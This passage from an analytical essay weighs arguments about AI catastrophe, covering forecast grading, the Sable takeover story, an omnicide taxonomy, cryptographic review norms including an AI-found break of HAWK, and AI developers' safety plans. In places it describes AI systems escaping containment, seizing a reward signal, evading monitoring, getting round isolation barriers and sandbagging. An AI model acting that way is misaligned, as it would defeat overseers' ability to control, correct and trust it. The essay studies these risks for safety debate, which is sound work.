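| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how they averaged the predictions. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, so they averaged within each category before combining the categories. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. On one important measure, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model but only 66% of the pace in their published graph, because the graph contained an error. They also could not decide whether an outburst from the chatbot Grok counted against their prediction that such extreme incidents would stop unless users provoked them. Someone else might have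 graded these predictions less generously, though the authors chose the lowest of the three averages.

Their finding about the race between companies bears on Buterin's objection. Kokotajlo had told Buterin that he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was rapidly improving itself. In 2025 the gap was smaller than that. This is only modest evidence in Buterin's favour, because a lead could grow once AIs do most of the research, and because Kokotajlo added that at least one of those companies would need an AI that was actually aligned.

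The scenario's authors moved their forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a leading company would value more than all its programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the authors' timelines slightly again. The scenario has AI surpass human coders in March 2027, so Kokotajlo, its lead author, probably still thinks it is too fast. Forecasters at FutureSearch had thought the timeline far-fetched because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention, but a year later they wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions looked "scarily close" to reality.

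More of the scenario's predictions can be checked at the end of 2026. By then, the scenario's leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion, and AI makes its software research 1.9 times as fast. The authors warn that even these results probably won't settle whether the intelligence explosion will begin in 2027.

None of this tests the ending, because Buterin and Kokotajlo could agree about every revenue figure and test score up to 2029 and still disagree about what happens in 2030. The authors' record so far is a reason to take them more seriously about how fast AI will improve, but it is weak evidence about whether a superhuman AI would be hostile or whether anyone could stop it.

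### The scenario in the book

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a different story in their September 2025 book. An AI called Sable escapes from the company that built it, acquires money and human helpers, and spreads an engineered disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for treatment and labour. They use the story to make an abstract argument easier to picture, not as a forecast. They are confident about the ending but not about how it would happen.

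Critics doubt the steps that turn intelligence into power. Kraus objects that new weapons may need slow laboratory work and that many other AIs might resist a takeover, and both objections apply to Sable as much as to any other AI. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a real superintelligence would find a better plan than the one two humans wrote down. That reply protects their conclusion if a step fails, but it also means the story can't do much to support the conclusion, because readers shouldn't ignore the steps that fail and still count the convincing ones as evidence. The warning about burdensome details suggests that many readers will count the convincing steps anyway.

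The story can still show that catastrophe is possible if every step in it could work. A critic who finds a step that couldn't work has a valid objection to this use of the story, and replying that the AI would have done something else doesn't answer it until someone specifies the alternative.

### When one path fails and another appears

Often a sceptic shows that a path would not work, someone offers another, and the sceptic complains that the scenario keeps changing. One commenter on Buterin's essay suspected that arguments about mechanisms usually stand in for a disagreement about how much smarter than people AI will be. If so, refuting one mechanism will rarely change anyone's mind.

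Offering another path is fair if there really are many independent ones. Suppose there are ten, each with a 3% chance of leading to catastrophe. The total risk is 26%, and it falls to 24% if a critic completely refutes one path. The person who feared catastrophe is right to remain worried, but should admit to being slightly less worried.

In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a survey respondent mentions two paths to catastrophe. One is a quick takeover like those in *AI 2027* and the book. The other is "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose their influence over the economy, politics and culture. Air filters might help against a quick takeover but would do nothing about gradual disempowerment. The respondent expects both to follow from AI surpassing people at everything within about five years, so the paths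 are not completely independent. A good argument that this won't happen would make both much less likely.

Critics should therefore look for a step that many paths share, such as an AI working unnoticed for months. Showing that this step is impossible would rule out all of those paths.

A series of failures is also evidence about paths nobody has examined. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that half of all proposed paths would survive expert criticism or that only one in twenty would. Before any are tested, a path has a 27.5% chance of surviving. If five in a row fail, the chance for the sixth falls to about 7%. The real chance may be lower, because people tend to offer their best examples first. Someone who is as confident after the fifth failure as before the first is not treating the paths as evidence, and it would be more honest to say so than to offer a sixth.

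The alignment researcher Abram Demski made two arguments in response to Buterin. The first was that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any plan people can think of. That argument would apply whatever Buterin had shown, so it doesn't address his evidence. The second was that all the defensive technology would come from AIs belonging to one coalition, which could withhold or weaken any piece that mattered. Many defences would then fail together for the same reason. People can check this second argument by watching whether the best AIs come from a few similar projects and whether those AIs cooperate against their users.

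Sceptics can be evasive in the same way. If someone shows that air filters would arrive too late, and the sceptic switches to immune boosters and then to devices that print medicine on the spot, the sceptic should also become a little less confident with each switch.

The results so far are mixed. RAND's team could not rule out engineered disease and found that heating the planet would work physically. The race ending looks possible if every leading AI is hostile and nobody notices. But in each case the AI has to gain a great deal of power over physical systems before people realise what it is doing. Critics who want to do more than rebut one story at a time could concentrate on that requirement.

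### Listing everyone who might intend it

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tried to answer "But how?" without depending on a single story. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort every possible case by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, another institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI. A case that fits several categories goes in the earliest one on this list.

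They illustrate the categories with stories. In the story where no one intends to kill, machines come to dominate the economy and politics until solar panels are more profitable than farms, and most people starve. In the story about states, governments program fleets of drones to retaliate automatically when a rival crosses a line, and small violations escalate into a world war. In the story about institutions, a conflict between robotics companies and governments gets out of control.

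The categories cover every case only because every killing is either intended by someone or not. The list makes it harder to forget that a catastrophe could happen without a hostile AI, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has thought of the mechanisms within each category, which are what sceptics usually ask about. It also leaves out a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies, and Critch and Tsimerman deliberately omit falling birth rates.

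RAND's team thought that extinction by any of their three technologies would require an actor who was trying to cause it, and this may be right for those technologies. But in the solar-panel story, people die as a side effect of something else, so not every path to extinction requires that intent. Someone who doubts that an AI would ever want to kill everyone still has to explain what would prevent this path. They could argue, for instance, that people would vote to protect their farmland long before they lost the ability to vote.

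The two teams also define success differently. RAND's nuclear scenario does not count as extinction because some people survive, but it could count as omnicide if almost everyone died.

Some of the dates in the taxonomy's stories have already passed. In the story about robotics companies, AI companies automate most of their own research in 2025. The grading of *AI 2027* found that AI was helping a lot with coding that year but less with other parts of AI research. This would be a serious error in a forecast, but Critch and Tsimerman offered their stories only as possibilities and did not estimate how likely any of the five categories is.

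### Stories for underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a way to turn stories about AI disasters into probability estimates. One team writes detailed accounts of possible disasters. A separate team of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, and decision-makers combine the results. The process then repeats, with each team learning from the other.

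There is a precedent in terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack in Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the time of day and the wind. Insurers can't work out what they would owe without knowing which buildings and workers are affected, so they need this detail even though nobody thinks this particular attack is likely.

Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard insurance formula. The total loss over a period is

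X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of disasters up to time t and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the average yearly loss is the number of disasters per year multiplied by the average loss from each. Suppose that one kind of disaster happens every 50 years and costs $200 billion, which averages $4 billion a year. Now suppose that another kind has never happened, but would strike once in 500 years and cost $10 trillion. It adds $20 billion a year. An analyst who relied only on the historical record would miss five-sixths of the risk.

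They divide disasters into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves some disasters from the third group to the second, where someone can estimate them. They expect this to reduce unjustified alarm as well as complacency, because a vague fear has no upper limit, while underwriters can assign a low probability to a specific story that doesn't make sense.

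The underwriters did not write the stories, which is an advantage because people who invent a scenario are likely to become attached to it. But they will still have read them, and the forecasters in Istanbul gave a higher probability to a break in relations between two countries when someone had supplied a reason for it. A simple precaution would be to have another group of underwriters estimate the risk of the same kind of disaster without seeing the story, and compare the two estimates.

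The method suits large but survivable disasters better than extinction. An insurer that underestimates flood risk eventually pays for the mistake, and its competitors learn from it. Nobody would collect on a policy against human extinction, so underwriters would never get that correction. They could still practice estimating the earlier steps of a scenario, such as how often AI agents escape their test environments or how long escapes go unnoticed, because those steps can happen many times before the last one does.

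## How do security engineers judge a defence that nobody has proved?

Security engineers often have to decide whether to rely on a defence that nobody has broken or proved safe. They have developed rules for this, mostly in cryptography, the design of codes that keep messages secret or show who sent them. Both sides of the argument about AI catastrophe borrow these rules, and tend to choose the ones that suit them.

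The oldest rule comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. He thought a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment and the manual, as long as the key (the secret setting that sender and receiver share) is safe. An army can change a stolen key quickly, but it might need years to replace a stolen design. Engineers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle assume the attacker knows everything about a system except the key.

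Schneier's law, named after the security expert Bruce Schneier, is that anyone, amateur or expert, can design a cipher that they can't break themselves. Philip Zimmermann, who later wrote the email encryption program PGP, devised a scheme as a student in the early 1970s that he thought even governments couldn't crack. Years later he found it in textbooks, where breaking it was a simple homework exercise. By the earlier formula for failed searches, designers' failure to find flaws in their own work is weak evidence that there are none, because they have a low chance of finding any that exist.

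A claim that a system is secure also needs a threat model, a description of what attackers want, what they know and what they can do. For example, researchers who attack the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher used almost everywhere, usually assume that an attacker can make the system encrypt any text and see the result. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack under this threat model that is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. But the attack works only on a weakened AES with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, and it needs about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen texts, far more than anyone could collect. Cryptographers study weakened versions to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has.

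Engineers trust an unproved design only after capable people have attacked it in the open. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public competitions in which teams publish their designs and others try to break them. Liu's (2025) *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, written on NIST's behalf during one of these competitions, invited cryptographers to attack the candidates and look for errors in their security proofs.

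AES won such a competition, and nobody has proved it secure. Matthew Green, who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), notes that it has withstood every significant attempt to break it since 2001, including a lot of secret testing by the US National Security Agency. So engineers rely on unproved defences, but only after many people have tried hard to break them.

### What a security proof covers

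Cryptographers also write security proofs, but these usually depend on an unproved assumption. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve some mathematical problem. If the problem is hard, the scheme is safe against the attacks that the proof considers. Cryptographers assume that the problem is hard because people have tried to solve it and failed.

The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein collects failures of such proofs in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog. In 2012, three researchers claimed very strong guarantees for one type of scheme, assuming certain problems about "ideal lattices" are hard. Bernstein writes that attacks have since damaged ideal lattices so much that no expert would now recommend relying on them.

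A proof can also leave a scheme much easier to break than the underlying problem is to solve. Bernstein found such a gap in FrodoKEM, which had a reputation as an especially cautious design. If people send about a trillion encrypted messages to one of its smaller keys, an attack that is large but feasible today can decrypt one of them. His finding disproved one of the official security claims, and the designers revised the scheme.

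Attackers may also do something the proof does not consider. The reference software for Kyber, a scheme that NIST has standardised, needed three rounds of emergency patches because attackers could learn secrets by measuring how long it took to run.

In a dispute about standards, Bernstein wants users of new schemes to keep an older layer of encryption as a backup, while his opponents would allow the new schemes to work alone. But he has also criticised the evidence on both sides of the argument about proofs. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), he points out that supporters say that proofs prevent the usual design errors, but offer only isolated examples. Critics have listed many "provably secure" schemes that failed, without counting how often other schemes fail.

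He also gives an example of a valid but useless proof, one showing that a scheme is as secure as itself. Someone who demands a proof that an AI system is safe should therefore say which assumptions the proof may use. A proof that a system is safe if its goals are harmless would be little help to anyone who doubts that they are.

### The rise and fall of HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets people check who sent a message, and it was designed to resist quantum computers. Its designers published it in 2022 and entered it in a NIST competition the next year. It was attractive because it was fast, had short signatures and needed only whole-number arithmetic.

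NIST received 50 submissions for additional digital signature schemes, accepted 40 and chose 14 for a second round (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*, 2024). It encouraged proofs of security but did not require them. After another 18 months of evaluation, nine candidates remained, including HAWK (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, May 2026).

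The HAWK signature scheme starts with a simple lattice, which is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. It then disguises the grid with a secret transformation. Anyone can see the disguised grid, but to forge signatures an attacker has to work out how to undo the disguise.

There had been earlier warning signs. In 2024 researchers broke one of the assumptions behind HAWK's security proof by using a symmetry, which is a way of moving the grid onto itself, such as a quarter turn of graph paper. The HAWK team changed the assumption to allow for this symmetry. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in *HAWK*, then showed that an attacker who knew another suitable symmetry could halve HAWK's "bits" of security. (A scheme with 100 bits of security takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps to break, so halving the bits would reduce that to about 2⁵⁰.) They said their result didn't affect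 HAWK's security, since they had no such symmetry, and that it supported the team's new assumption.

Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, writes that over these years HAWK's proofs became more rigorous while their foundation became less clean. Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, refuted the designers' claim that HAWK had certain extra protections without modification. The official software barely checked keys that an attacker might supply.

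Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the missing symmetry in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher running the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on how to organise the work. Anthropic reports that one AI agent rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, while another worked out how to use it.

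*HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, estimates how much its attack weakens HAWK. The designers had thought that recovering a key of HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, would take 2¹⁵⁰ basic computing steps. Straznickas and Weis reduced this to at most 2¹⁰⁸, and their less rigorous estimate is about 2⁸¹, which has roughly half the original exponent.

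Nobody has recovered a key for HAWK-512. Straznickas and Weis recovered keys only for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers published for people to attack. That took a few hours on one large server.

Even 2¹⁰⁸ steps are impractical, but HAWK had to meet a stricter standard. In an earlier competition, NIST required schemes to be at least as hard to break as finding an AES key, which it estimated would take about 2¹⁴³ steps. HAWK-512 met that standard before the attack, but afterwards it fell short by a factor of over 30 billion.

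The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic published the result on 28 July 2026, and that the HAWK team confirmed it and withdrew the scheme the next day. Doubling the size of the keys would have restored the lost security, but it would also have made HAWK too inefficient to compete. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so no one had to replace it.

### What does surviving review show?

Two rounds of expert review missed a flaw in HAWK that a machine found in less than three days, but the reviewers had come close, so the miss doesn't show that expert review is worthless. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks almost succeeded, and that a person reached similar results later the same week. Daniël van Gent thinks that his work with Ludo Pulles was only one modest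 step short. Cryptography Engineering makes a similar point more critically, noting that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that everyone already had.

The same formula shows how much reassurance review can give. Suppose a new scheme has a 40% chance of containing a serious flaw, and each year of review has a 50% chance of finding a flaw if one is there. If two years of review find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 14%, so about one in seven schemes with that record would still have one.

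A clean record is stronger evidence when the searcher is better. If an AI system that finds 80% of the remaining flaws also examines the scheme and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 3%. Saarinen's optimistic version is that "AI can't find bugs that aren't there". But a clean record from before such systems existed is weak evidence against flaws that only they would notice. HAWK's threat model allowed for attackers with quantum computers, but most of the people testing it had no AI as good as Mythos.

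The AI systems that people most want to control would be better at finding flaws than the people who tested the controls. If a safeguard has survived two years of attack by people and today's models, that is useful evidence that they can't get round it, but the safeguard could be far less likely to stop a much more capable system.

Partial attacks are hard to interpret. In HAWK's case they were early signs of a serious weakness. But cryptographers have published attacks on seven-round AES for well over a decade without threatening the full cipher. Anthropic's improved attack would still take around 2⁸⁹ operations, even for someone who had somehow obtained the chosen texts. One difference is that van Gent and Pulles had said exactly which discovery would turn their partial result on HAWK into a real attack, so people knew what to look for.

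HAWK is only one case, and people have heard of it because it failed. Bernstein uses a better sample, the 69 schemes that NIST posted in 2017 at the start of its earlier competition. Researchers publicly broke 20 of them during the first round. By 2023, the known failure rate was "strikingly high" even among the schemes that were still unbroken after the first round and among those that NIST picked to continue. Bernstein also cites an estimate, based on the 15 entries in the competition that produced AES, that about a third of new ciphers are broken within a year.

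Some schemes failed late in their evaluation, or after it. NIST advanced a scheme called SIKE to the fourth round of its competition, and a few weeks later researchers broke it completely with an attack that took about an hour on a laptop. A European project recommended SFLASH, a signature scheme for smartcards, in 2003 after years of evaluation. In 2007, researchers showed how to forge a signature in about a second, after a few minutes of preparation.

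As NIST intended, these competitions found the failures before people depended on the schemes. They also gave a count of how often confident, competent designers turn out to be wrong, which arguments about AI mostly lack. Nobody can make a similar count for methods of controlling superhuman AI, because nobody has used those methods on a superhuman system.

### From attackers to AI

In machine learning too, researchers have repeatedly broken defences that looked strong in standard tests by tailoring attacks to them. Yudkowsky wants people who build advanced AI to go further and adopt the security mindset, the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail and distrusting it until there is positive reason to trust it. He argued for this in 2017 in two dialogues between Coral, a security expert, and Amber, who has invested in a risky company.

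The first dialogue distinguishes the security mindset, which aims to depend on as few assumptions as possible, from "ordinary paranoia", which defends against the attacks one can think of. An ordinary paranoid who worries about someone stealing a file of passwords might encrypt or hide it. Someone with the security mindset would instead store only scrambled versions, which can be used to check a password but not to reveal it. A thief then gains much less, even if the theft happens in a way nobody foresaw.

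In the second, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber's company plans to build drones that will fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr Topaz, intends to think about security once a prototype works. When Amber worries that people might trick the drones into handing out money, he answers that of course nobody will program them to do that. Coral thinks this answer alone shows that the project is hopeless. Topaz pictures the drones working as intended and doesn't look for ways they might fail, which security depends on.

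Amber then asks whether a little advice could at least raise the chance of success from 0% to 10%. Coral replies that advice multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are a million to one, a fivefold improvement leaves them at 200,000 to one. The same improvement in the odds would raise another project's chance from 15% to about 47%. So if Yudkowsky is right, safety advice does the most good for projects that already take the problem seriously, and almost none for careless ones.

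Yudkowsky argues that in AI, the search for the best way to achieve a goal takes the place of the attacker, even though a well-made AI would not be an enemy. He says a powerful system will try possibilities its designers never considered and settle on whichever scores highest, including any that exploit a mistake in how they specified the goal. His standard example is AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined people training it by controlling the signal. A student of Hutter's noticed that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the signal itself. AIXI would not be malfunctioning if it did this, since its equations require it to maximise reward.

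### Is there an adversary?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejected the comparison with computer security in a 2023 reply to an interview with Yudkowsky. He argued that security is so hard because intelligent attackers look for the one case the designers missed, whereas a training process adjusts a network's numbers to improve its score and does not search for ways to defeat the people who run it. If he is right, the high failure rate of new ciphers is a poor guide to how often new training methods will fail.

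Other facts about neural networks support Pope. Networks tolerate changes that would break ordinary software. For example, researchers can sometimes average the numbers inside several trained versions of a model and get a better one, which wouldn't work with versions of an operating system. People who work with networks therefore have some reason to expect small mistakes to do little damage.

The usual reply is that even if the training process is not an adversary, a misaligned system that came out of it would be. Once such a system can plan, it could study its monitoring for weak points as deliberately as any hacker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already got round the barriers meant to isolate them from one another.

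Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different stages. While people are shaping a system's goals, the main danger is error, and ordinary engineering practices such as testing and gradual improvement have a fair chance of working. Training can still produce behaviour that exploits a badly designed reward, as when a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles, but it finds such loopholes by trial and error. After training, nobody can yet be sure which goals the system has. Any defence meant to contain it if its goals are wrong must work against an intelligent opponent, because the defence matters only if the system is one.

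The reply to Pope therefore justifies judging containment by the standards of security, but it does not show that containment will be needed. Someone who says that alignment will fail because most ciphers fail is assuming an attacker at a stage where there may not be one. But saying that an AI's guards are adequate because today's models rarely misbehave ignores the attacker that those guards would have to face.

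Even a perfectly aligned system has human attackers. People constantly try to trick chatbots into giving them dangerous information, and criminals could steal a model or corrupt the data its developers train it on. So engineers need the security mindset whatever they think about misaligned AI, although most of these attacks would fall well short of a catastrophe.

### Show that it breaks

Hackers also expect anyone who claims to have found a weakness to produce a proof of concept, a working demonstration that it can be exploited. The rude version of this rule is "POC or GTFO", meaning roughly that anyone without one should go away. In a 2023 LessWrong post, a writer called lc recommended the norm as a partial cure for vague arguments about AI alignment.

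According to lc, vague predictions of disaster have an unfair advantage. People remember the company that hackers ruined and don't notice the many that had an ordinary year, so someone who warns about everything will eventually look wise. It is also easy to describe an attack that sounds convincing to a competent programmer but would not work. Beginners keep finding attacks that "almost" work because real systems contain obstacles they didn't think of, and a demonstration shows whether an attack gets past those obstacles.

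In June 2026 four researchers published a paper arguing that an attacker could recover HAWK's secret keys in a time that grows only moderately with key size. That would have been far worse than what Anthropic found. Their argument depended on four mathematical guesses, which they called "very plausible". Because they had not tested the guesses, they said they were not claiming that HAWK was broken.

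Saarinen used a few hundred AI prompts over two days to try to turn the paper into a working program. On a tiny version of HAWK, the key step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts. On a version twice that size, it failed in all 51. The problem was the fourth guess, without which there was no reason to think the attack would be fast. One of the four researchers later acknowledged that colleagues had used AI to find that one of the guesses was invalid.

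Anthropic's two results show the same contrast. Anyone can run the HAWK-256 attack and see whether the recovered key signs messages. The AES attack takes too much computation to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that a method Mythos had found in about a week was correct. Cryptography Engineering warns that AI models are better at producing results that look real than real ones. If so, demonstrations will become more important as AI makes plausible arguments easier to produce.

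### Which claim needs the evidence?

Under these norms, designers must let the world attack a system before anyone trusts it, and critics must produce a working attack before anyone believes them. The difference is reasonable because the two are making different claims. A designer who calls a system secure is claiming that every attack within the threat model fails, which no list of failed attacks can establish for certain, while a critic who calls it broken can prove it with a single working attack.

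Many systems meet neither the standard for being called secure nor the standard for being called broken. Bernstein applies both standards to the same schemes. When he counts failures, he counts a scheme as broken only if an attack on it is clearly good enough, so that the count includes only known failures. He then warns that the true failure rate could be much higher, so readers shouldn't treat the unbroken schemes as safe.

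The AI debate has the same middle group. A critic who says that a particular method for controlling AI will fail is claiming that it is broken, and should be able to describe how or, preferably, show it in a small experiment. A company that says its method will keep superhuman AI under control is claiming that it is secure, and needs more evidence than the fact that nobody has shown it a way round the method, especially if few outsiders have been able to try. A safety case is one way to organise that evidence. If neither the critic nor the company can support their claim, nobody knows whether the method works.

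Nobody can reasonably ask for a full demonstration of AI catastrophe, because it would come too late to act on. The HAWK team withdrew without a full demonstration of the attack. They had seen it work on a version too small for real use, and they had a mathematical argument about how much computation it would take on the larger ones. Worried researchers can try to make a similar case by showing that a current model deceives its overseers or gets out of a restricted environment, and then arguing that a stronger model would do so more effectively.

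The second part is much harder for AI. Straznickas and Weis proved how the size of the hardest step in their attack grows with the size of the key. Nobody has a comparable theorem about how deception grows with a model's ability, and more capable models might also be easier to train well. Small demonstrations can show that a type of failure is possible, which is enough to answer a sceptic who says no AI would ever behave that way. But people can reasonably dispute how far the results extrapolate to superhuman systems.

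### "Do not trust it" and "it will fail"

Pessimists sometimes go from saying that nobody should trust a safety method to saying that it will fail. NIST's earlier competition shows that these are different claims. In 2017 a bank would have been right not to rely on any of the 69 new schemes alone, but someone who predicted that researchers would break all of them in the first round would have been wrong about 49.

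Distrust can be reasonable even if failure is unlikely. Suppose a new lock has a 5% chance of a flaw that would let thieves empty a vault. A bank with a better lock available should reject the new one, even though the new one would probably have kept thieves out. The decision depends on how likely failure is, how bad it would be, and what the alternatives are. Someone who shows that companies cannot justify trusting their alignment methods has given a strong reason for caution, but has not shown that the probability of catastrophe is 90%, or even 50%.

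Coral makes this jump when she says that Topaz's project is doomed. Her guess may be fair for drones that carry money around in public, because thieves would look for flaws. For AI, it would need a further argument that something is likely to look for the flaws and be able to use them. Her million-to-one odds are invented for the dialogue, and nobody has measured anything like them for an AI project.

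Engineers do not demand near-certainty for every system. Coral herself says that if software doesn't destroy anything important when it fails, it is probably better to fix bugs as they appear. People use web browsers that contain undiscovered flaws because developers can send out a patch. Kyber remained a standard despite its timing flaws because programmers could fix the software without changing the design. When a failure would do serious damage, engineers can add a second defence. Bernstein wants to do this by keeping the older encryption, which he compares to wearing a seatbelt.

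The standard for a defence should therefore be stricter when people could not recover from its failure. Yudkowsky wants the strictest standard because he thinks the first serious failure of a superhuman system would leave nobody able to correct it. Someone who expects many smaller failures first can accept more risk in today's systems, but only if developers learn from those failures and tighten the standard before they build a system whose failure they could not reverse.

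## Does anyone have a concrete path to safety?

Anyone who proposes a plan for keeping superhuman AI under control should have to answer the questions sceptics ask about extinction scenarios. They should specify which systems the plan covers, who does what and in what order, how anyone would notice that a step had failed, and what would happen then. The plan also has to work for every developer who could cause a catastrophe, for as long as the danger lasts.

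A merely possible path is easy to describe. A company trains a system that behaves well, tests it and releases it, and the system keeps behaving well. To rely on such a path, people need reasons to think each step will work, and hazardous industries have a standard way of setting out those reasons.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose the owner of an office building claims that its lift is safe for eight people. The argument is that the cable can hold far more than eight people, and that a brake will stop the lift if the cable snaps. The evidence is a load test, a brake test and the maintenance records. A critic can attack a specific part of the case, for instance by pointing out that the engineers tested the brake only with the lift empty.

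British nuclear regulators were among the first to ask for such cases. The offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that operators have to show the regulator how they had identified and controlled the major hazards, instead of just following detailed rules.

A safety case can also make people complacent. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, concluded in 2009 that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for over thirty years. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that the format encourages this mistake, since someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence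 that it is. She wanted analysts to try to show that it is unsafe. (Someone hired to write a "danger case" would presumably have the opposite bias.)

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, sorts the arguments a developer could make that its AI won't cause a catastrophe. The developer could argue that the AI is unable to cause one, that control measures would stop it, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try even if it could. For systems too advanced for people to assess, developers might have to defer to other AIs that they have reason to trust. Clymer and his colleagues expect that developers will have to move from the first argument towards the others as AI becomes more capable.

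### What have the developers published?

Google DeepMind published its plan in April 2025 as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues. The company would guard against deliberate misuse by testing models for dangerous abilities, limiting who can use those abilities and protecting the models from theft. It has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, which requires people to judge its work correctly even when they can't fully follow it. Shah and colleagues want AI to help with this, for example by having two copies of a model debate so that each points out the other's mistakes. The second is to monitor and restrict the model as if it were an employee who might be working for an enemy.

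The plan assumes that AI will improve without large, sudden jumps as developers put in more computing power and research, so that tests on one generation are informative about the next. It also allows for AI speeding up AI research, in which case AI would have to do much of the safety work too. Shah and colleagues present the plan as a research agenda with many open problems. It covers AI that matches roughly the top 1% of skilled adults at mental work, which is well short of the superintelligence that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

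Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is closer to a safety case, with eight numbered claims about misalignment and a list of ways they could be wrong. But it covers models the company already has. For more capable ones, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that companies "pace the frontier". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that each company give outside evaluators "employee-like access", which he calls the key step in verifying any commitment about pace.

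Anthropic has loosened its own commitments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes a critic's complaint that the latest version of the company's safety policy drops a promise to slow down or stop if the company can't give enough assurance about the risk, regardless of what its competitors do. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Without that promise, stopping in time depends more on what other companies agree to.

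The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. Above "high", the company needs safeguards before it releases a model, and above "critical" it also needs them during development. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough at the critical level, and the framework called for halting further development until it had. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly, and that this needed more technical work. A month earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

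| Developer | Step | What exists | What superhuman AI would still require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Test for dangerous abilities and restrict access | Routine on current models | Tests hard enough to find the limits of new models |
| Google DeepMind | Use AI to help people judge AI's work | Small experiments | Evidence that it works when the AI is far more capable than the judge |
| Google DeepMind | Treat the model as a possible enemy | Early forms of monitoring and confinement | Barriers that a better planner can't get round |
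| Anthropic | Look for hidden misalignment | Audits that find some deliberately planted flaws | A way to rule out flaws that nobody planted |
| Anthropic | Pace development under outside inspection | Evaluators inside the company | Agreement among rivals |
| OpenAI | Add safeguards at each threshold | Safeguards for the "high" level | Safeguards for the "critical" level |
| OpenAI | Automate research, including safety research | AI that does part of the work | Reason to trust the results |

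The existing steps mostly detect or contain problems in current systems. For superhuman systems, the plans mostly rely on unfinished research, and all three companies expect AI to do much of the work.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this can't work. Kraus quotes their view that an AI able to discover useful alignment techniques on its own "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". They accept that AI could help people look inside other AIs, but add that seeing a problem doesn't mean you can fix it. Kraus replies that it is hard to rule out an AI capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to kill anyone.

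Kraus's reply seems right about ideas, since people can use a good idea from an untrustworthy source if they can check it. But while a computer can verify a mathematical proof no matter who wrote it, no comparable test can show whether an alignment method would work on a system nobody has built. An AI could also deliberately do slightly worse work across many tasks, which is known as diffuse sandbagging. Anthropic treats this as a separate threat and claims that its safeguards would probably prevent it from causing a catastrophe. The companies' plans depend on that claim remaining true for the models that will do the alignment research.

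### The AI Safety Index

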